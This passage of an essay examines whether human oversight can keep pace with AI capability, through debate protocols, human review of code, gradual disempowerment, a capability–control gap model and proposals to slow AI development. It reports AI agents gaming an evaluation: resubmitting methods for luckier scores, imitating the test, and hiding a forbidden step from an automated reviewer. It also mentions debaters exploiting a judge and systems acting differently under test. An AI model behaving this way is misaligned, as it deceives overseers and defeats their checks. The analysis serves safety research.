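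The verifier becomes almost certain that the prover's claim is true, even though she never sees its truth directly. Her coin tosses let her do this because he can't predict them and can answer reliably only if the claim is true.

The method works for much harder questions. In 1990, the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with modest computing power can check the answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE by questioning a single prover of unlimited power. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

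*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. A novice can't tell whether a move in Go is good. But if two equally strong programs play on from that move, the novice can count the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, when there are only 18. The judge asks her to give separate counts for each half of the range. If they add up to 19, at least one of them must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names a half with a wrong count, and she has to split that half in the same way.

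| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 |

After six steps, Alice has to claim that 63 is prime, and the judge sees that it is 7 × 9. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the primes below a billion would take about 30. Ashby illustrates halving with a search for one atom among the roughly 10⁷³ he reckoned were in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take far longer than the age of the universe, but asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would take just over four minutes.

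Each time the problem doubles in size, the judge's work grows by one step, whereas the dial's controller, with four responses, fell behind as the disturbances doubled. In theory, debate with perfect play lets a judge with modest computing power answer any question in PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues call this result only an analogy for people judging AI systems. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where it holds. In their one small experiment, two programs each tried to persuade an image classifier of their answer by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. When the classifier could see only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

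The theorem also leaves open whether training will produce good debaters, and a winning honest strategy is no help if training never finds it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that people could supervise AI systems that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that research on such supervision should focus on what systems can learn.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

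Bob wins the argument about primes because he can count them correctly in each half. In the 2018 theory, both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. In exchange, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, instead of examining only the disputed part.

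Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the efficiency of halving without giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Their main obstacle is an argument that both debaters know is false but in which neither can find the mistake.

Factoring is an example. Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't identify it without finding a factor, which neither debater can do. If the rules require him to point to a false claim, he can only guess, and he will probably lose even though he is right.

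Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to locate the mistake. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability, and she has to say which of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction. Suppose exactly one of her ten claims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one. If Alice says one of these figures is too high, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, so her confusing argument doesn't help her.

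The new rules also make some honest arguments fail. Suppose an argument needs all of its hundred steps to be right. If Bob can cast a 1% doubt on each step, the doubts could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that most studies don't really support the drug is then at most 4%, even if the mistakes tend to occur together.

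If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but people would lose the benefit of some true conclusions, and a less patient developer might accept them anyway. The theory was also hard to check. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

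### Where checking fails

The debate about primes ends with a question that anyone can settle, but no such question decides whether a research programme is worth pursuing or a city is pleasant to live in. Debate may still help, because people can often recognise a better choice without being able to write down what makes it better. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to list her requirements, but she does have to know what she wants once she has heard the relevant facts.

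People may not know what they want, or may disagree about it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and achieve them reliably, and notes that goals may be vague or never put into words. A checker who replaces such a goal with something measurable can correctly verify the wrong thing. For example, a hospital could confirm that a scheduling system has cut its average waiting time without noticing that the system did so by turning away the patients who needed the longest appointments.

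Checking also fails when the relevant facts don't exist yet. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. A policy whose effects take years to appear poses a similar problem, because the debaters can compare forecasts but the judge can't check them before the decision. If a medical system makes a thousand decisions a day and a side effect takes two years to appear, the system will have made 730,000 decisions before anyone sees the first case.

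Chin and colleagues say that a control loop can fail when its indicators lag behind events. Having many possible responses doesn't help a controller who learns too late which one she needed. In Ashby's game, if she has to press a button before she knows where the pointer has gone, her four buttons are no better than one.

Finally, the judge can be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this by basing its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a check passes half of all false claims, and the person makes a mistake in one check out of ten. A false claim then survives each round at most 60% of the time, and ten independent rounds at most 0.6% of the time. If the person made no mistakes, the second figure would be 0.1%. But if the same misconception affects every round, the rounds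 aren't independent, and repeating the check may achieve nothing.

Experiments suggest that debate helps human judges, though not by much so far. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in short turns. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI system argued for an answer that was sometimes wrong, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

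The people who read debates started about ten points lower, so comparing only the final scores gives debate a smaller advantage of about nine points. Random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for supervising anything dangerous. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Weaker AI models made less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. This matters for any plan to save people's time by having weaker AI systems do the checking.

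Carro and colleagues also review attempts to use debate in training. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. In another, debate reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. A design that gives the judge an easier task may do better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can check, and reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

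### The form of the premise that survives

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) reports that, in tests between AI models, weaker overseers succeed less often as the capability gap widens, at rates that differ greatly by task. This supports part of the matching premise, since a wider gap makes oversight less reliable if nothing else changes. But a gradual decline that varies by task is poor evidence for a single limit beyond which control fails. People can also change other things as the gap grows.

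One version of the premise that would fit both the theory and the experiments is that people can control a system only if they can prevent every outcome they couldn't accept, or notice and correct it in time. They may do this with restrictions, their own responses, and tools they have good reason to trust. This version is hard to deny, but it is no longer about intelligence, so rising capability doesn't by itself violate it.

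The defender now has to show how growth would break this condition and so lead to loss of control. The most plausible ways are that people give a useful system more access, which adds to the disturbances they have to handle, or that the system finds a disturbance they have no response to. The system might also produce work whose faults nobody can find, or become better at persuading judges than at being right. All of these could happen, depending on the task and on what people do about it.

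Someone who expects control to last must also support that claim. The ease of checking a number's factors is little evidence that people can check a research plan. A tool can help them only if they have some basis for trusting it. They may have one when the tool produces a formal proof, because a short, well-understood program can verify each step, but they are much less likely to have one when it gives advice.

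The limit in the matching premise could therefore fall at any level of capability. People could check the answers of a system that factors numbers on an isolated computer, and switch it off, however good it became at factoring. They might already fail the condition with a system that recommends economic policies whose effects take 20 years to appear, even if it were no more capable than the economists it replaced.

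## Whether human control can keep pace

People who can judge a machine's work and know how to stop it may still act too late, like a driver who brakes correctly but too close to a wall. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines could escape control in this way without being more intelligent than people. Because people act slowly, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". He allowed that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, too soon for their criticism to matter.

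Wiener's example of a bottle factory doesn't require a clever machine. The owner programs the factory for maximum output, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He understood the factory and could have switched it off, but he didn't know in time that he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles can't stand because he can't sense the position of his own body.

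The owner could have fitted a device that stops production when the warehouse is full. Such a device acts at machine speed, but someone has to foresee the danger before installing it. Wiener advised that before people start a machine they can't interrupt, they should be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want.

Wiener was defending Butler's prediction that machines might come to dominate people, but his argument applies even to a machine that never improves, because it can still be too fast for its operator. Improvement makes the problem more common, since faster machines leave less time to react, and it also gives people a reason to stop trying to keep up.

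### The cost of keeping people in the process

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. A machine then does nine of those hours of work 100 times faster, in a little over five minutes. The person still needs an hour for the rest, so the job gets done only about nine times faster. If the machine did all of the work at that speed, the job would take six minutes.

| Speed of the machine | Whole job, with people doing a tenth | Whole job, without people | Gain from removing people |
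| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times human speed | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.9-fold |
| 100 times | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster | 10.9-fold |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 101-fold |

The people work equally well in every row, but the gain from removing them grows almost in proportion to the machine's speed. As the last two rows show, a firm that keeps them may gain very little from buying a machine ten times as fast.

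Firms can hire more reviewers to finish more jobs a day, although each job still takes over an hour. They can also involve people in only one job in ten. With the machine at 100 times human speed, the average job would then take 12 minutes, twice as long as with no people. That is a good compromise if the firm can tell in advance which tenth of the jobs needs a person.

### Code review at one company

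*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company that ran into this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. These are proposed code changes that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague reviews them.

The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing them with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output per active developer rose 2.1-fold. The researchers' main estimate of the increase linked to AI is about 1.5-fold.

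Review did not grow as fast as the code.

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout and handled the extra load mostly by approving changes without comment.

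Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which he and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of changes that undid earlier ones was also flat or slightly lower. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or faults may be building up unnoticed.

The data can't settle this, because a merge rate stays high if reviewers approve changes without reading them, and developers undo only the faults they notice. The study also provides little evidence about rare disasters, since a fault that occurred once in 100,000 changes would turn up about twice in all the company's records.

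Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company was unusually favourable to it and set no limits on spending, so the researchers treat their estimate of the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. For the argument about control, the study is good evidence that people give up checking when machines produce more than people can check. But the company chose to give up human review and could bring it back.

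### Handing over decisions without a conflict

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such choices could add up to a change that people can't undo, even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems have always needed people to run them. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to listen to them. It would have much less reason to if most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies.

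Competition then pushes people out. A company that insists on strict human oversight is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so it loses business or changes its policy. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do it and makes the handover more likely.

The earlier version of the no-conflict argument didn't explain why people couldn't reverse their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues find a reason in the connections between the economy, culture and the state. For example, voters might pass laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit influencing voters and lawmakers. As people lose economic influence, they also lose some of their means of defending themselves politically.

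People might grow richer during this process, at least for a time, so prosperity isn't evidence against the theory. This makes it harder to test, but some of its steps are measurable. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI labour replaces human labour as they expect, that share should fall towards zero.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their feedback runs in only one direction, with each loss of influence leading to another and society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In past technological changes, people organised, fought over the outcome and sometimes reversed it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. He also argues that people react to what they expect as well as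 to what has happened, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing control could therefore provoke resistance long before control is gone.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people could resist losing control, and doubt that they could coordinate well enough. Neither side can prove its case from history, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every kind of mental work. But Jedlička is right that a forecast of irreversible loss of control has to explain why resistance would fail, and influence over lawmakers is only a partial explanation.

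Law can counter the pressure to drop human review. Suppose review costs a firm $100 a job and prevents a fault that would otherwise occur once in a thousand jobs and do $200,000 of harm. Review is worth paying for because it prevents an expected $200 of harm per job. But if the firm would bear only a quarter of that harm, or $50 a job, it saves money by skipping review. Full liability would make review the less expensive choice. A law requiring all competitors to carry out reviews would also keep careful firms from losing business to those that skip them. Regulators can also take away a firm's licence, as happened to Cruise.

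Making firms fully liable for harm answers the claim that competition must remove people, but only for some kinds of harm. Courts can compensate an injured patient more easily than a public that has slowly lost influence over its economy. A rival in another country may face no such law. Liability also encourages firms to prevent harm as cheaply as possible. If an AI reviewer catches more faults than a person for less money, the firm has another reason to replace the person.

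Lawmakers could require human review, but it is much easier to require a reviewer's signature than their attention. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, human review works only if the reviewer has good enough evidence, enough time to judge it, and both the power and the practical means to step in. Otherwise, approval becomes a formality. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the same problem could affect a whole society, with people keeping their votes and formal authority while actual power lies elsewhere. It presents a theory of how institutions behave but doesn't demonstrate that this outcome will occur.

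Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a town that hands its water system over to software it can't follow still controls its water supply if it can test the water, change supplier and go back to manual operation, but it loses that control if nobody remembers how to run the pumps.

### How long a margin lasts

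Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, who wrote *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the race between machines and safeguards as a "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have important consequences. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt AI systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens.

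They warn that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because safeguards may still have enough margin. A constant or narrowing gap may also be too wide to be safe. They also point out that there is no agreed unit for either quantity, so the formula can be used to organise a discussion but not yet to measure anything.

Even with an invented unit, the formula can show what different growth rates would imply. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, while control, defined as the highest capability people can control, starts at 8. The table shows three possible paths for control.

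| Months | Capability | Control doubles every 6 months | Control gains 1 every 4 months | Control doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 32 | 11 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 51 | 12 | 128 |
| 24 | 64 | 128 | 14 | 512 |
| 36 | 512 | 512 | 17 | 4,096 |

If control doubles every six months, the margin runs out after 36 months. If control gains one unit every four months, the margin runs out between months 12 and 16. If control doubles as fast as capability, the margin stays eightfold as long as both trends last.

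When both quantities double at steady rates, the time left is

months left = log₂(margin) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

where capability doubles every a months and control every b months, with b larger than a. Starting with a sixteenfold margin instead of an eightfold one extends the 36 months to 48. Speeding up control so that it doubles every five months instead of six extends them to 60. Modest changes in the growth rate of control can therefore matter more than a large head start.

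The case with a six-month doubling also shows that simple subtraction can mislead. Control leads by 7 units at the start, 24 after a year and 64 after two years. The lead peaks at nearly 76 units around month 29, then disappears within seven months. Someone who watched only the difference would see the safeguards pulling ahead for more than two years. The ratio gives a much better warning because it falls steadily from the beginning.

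The assumption about capability is close to METR's recent time-horizon figures, but these mostly cover software tasks. No comparable measure exists for control, so we can't tell which column of the table matches reality. The evidence does suggest which parts of control can grow quickly.

Human checking grows slowly. At the company He and colleagues studied, the volume of code doubled about every eight months, while the number of reviewers was on pace to double in nearly two years. Governments may be slower still. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If a law takes two years to pass and capability doubles every four months, capability will have grown 64-fold by the time it passes. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by writing rules that apply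 at any level of capability, such as a ban on connecting untested systems to hospital equipment.

Automated checking can grow much faster. The number of code changes that AI systems reviewed at the same company rose about 14-fold. But that count doesn't measure the quality of the reviews, and many careless reviews may add less control than a few careful ones. For control to keep doubling every few months, AI systems will probably have to supply most of the increase, and people will need good reasons to trust them.

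### AI systems that do alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether AI could help alignment research as much as it already helps develop new models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a more concrete answer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

The researchers tested ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. It could then see the other agents' results and try again. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

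The automated researchers' best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers $150.

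The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If each score had a random error of about three percentage points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high. Luck of that size is far too small to explain the difference on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it.

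The choice of problems is a more important limit. A blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers have already described and can measure. People had to discover those failures and build the tests before the agents could start. They can't set the agents the same kind of task for failures they haven't noticed or work they can't score. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because automated research is more dangerous where people's judgement is too weak to catch its mistakes.

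The study is therefore good evidence that one part of control, the repair of known faults, can improve quickly. If most danger comes from unknown faults, even fast progress of this kind might not make people much safer.

Control can also get weaker. Developers can look, often with another model's help, for signs of trouble in the steps that reasoning models write out before answering. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. None of the three cases in the table allows for a decline in control. If control as a whole halved every 12 months while capability doubled every four, the eightfold margin would last only nine months. But losing one method need not weaken control as a whole, because a developer can restrict what a model may do without reading its reasoning.

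### When AI checks AI

Suppose people can't check AI system A's work, so they use system B to check it. They now need a reason to trust B. If they can't check B's judgements either, they might use system C, but then they need a reason to trust C. Adding systems never solves this problem unless, at some point, people have evidence that doesn't depend on another AI system's judgement.

In the August study, Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4%, about 38 runs, in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The agents and the reviewer that approved each method's code were both Claude Opus 4.8. Detecting these cases is encouraging, but the 2.4% doesn't include any cheating that escaped detection.

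Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of faults. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they share, all three miss about 5%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 5%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers some evidence on this from scientific publishing, where 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. This suggests that three AI reviewers provide much less variety than three people, though it doesn't prove that AI reviewers overlook the same faults. Pairs of one human and one AI reviewer overlapped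 only 5.1% of the time, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel can still bring in new criticisms.

Trust could also erode from one generation to the next. A developer might use today's model, which people have tested thoroughly, to check the next one, then use that new model to check its successor. If each step had a 98% chance of passing on a trustworthy checker, all ten of ten steps would succeed about 82% of the time. At one generation every four months, ten steps would take a little over three years.

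People can sometimes get their own evidence about an automated checker. They can insert known faults and count how many it finds. If it finds all 300 in a representative sample, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of faults of that kind. The checker can also produce evidence that a person or a simple program can verify, such as an input that makes a program crash. Both methods work less well against faults nobody has imagined, or systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

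It is therefore reasonable to trust AI to oversee AI where such evidence exists. Elsewhere that trust is an assumption, and faster automated research can supply the missing evidence only if it produces results that people can test.

### Slowing capability down

The other way to preserve a margin is to slow the growth of capability. In the example where capability doubles every four months and control every six, the margin lasts 36 months. If capability doubled every five months, the margin would last 90 months, and capability would still grow more than fivefold a year.

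A temporary pause can also delay the point when the margin of control runs out by longer than the pause itself, but only if control improves quickly in the meantime. If control doubles every six months, a six-month pause doubles the margin and makes it last 18 months longer. If control gains only one unit every four months, the same pause delays that point by less than seven months. A pause could even slow the work on control, since the agents in the August study ran on one of Anthropic's most capable models and better models might do better research.

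In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks has time to catch up. He had previously favoured building AI carefully while competing on safety. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that early signs of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face changed his mind.

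He proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. AI companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and eventually governments would seek some agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

A company that slows down alone may achieve little. Suppose a leading company is four months ahead of a rival and both double their models' capability every four months. If the leader slows to a doubling every eight months, the rival catches up after eight months, and from then on the most advanced AI improves as fast as before. The proposal therefore includes coordination between companies. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down together, so Amodei asked for exemptions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should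 pace their progress but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting on safety measures.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public. A company in that position could benefit from rules that held everyone else back, even if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere. The objection is a stronger argument for public oversight than against slowing down, because Amodei's commercial interests don't affect how fast capability or control is growing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but said a handful of organisations must not control the technology.

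Governments responded less warmly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in the days after the essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each government had reason to fear that the other would not slow down, which is the problem companies face with their competitors, but on a larger scale.

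The companies acted mostly on the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows how useful inside access can be, but because of the company's redactions, the public still has to take much on trust.

An evaluator's report that capability is growing too fast slows development only if someone acts on it. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, and has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Epoch AI's capability index was still rising at its earlier pace. But a two-year trend would barely show a slowdown that began in September, so it is too early to conclude that the companies have ignored their own advice.
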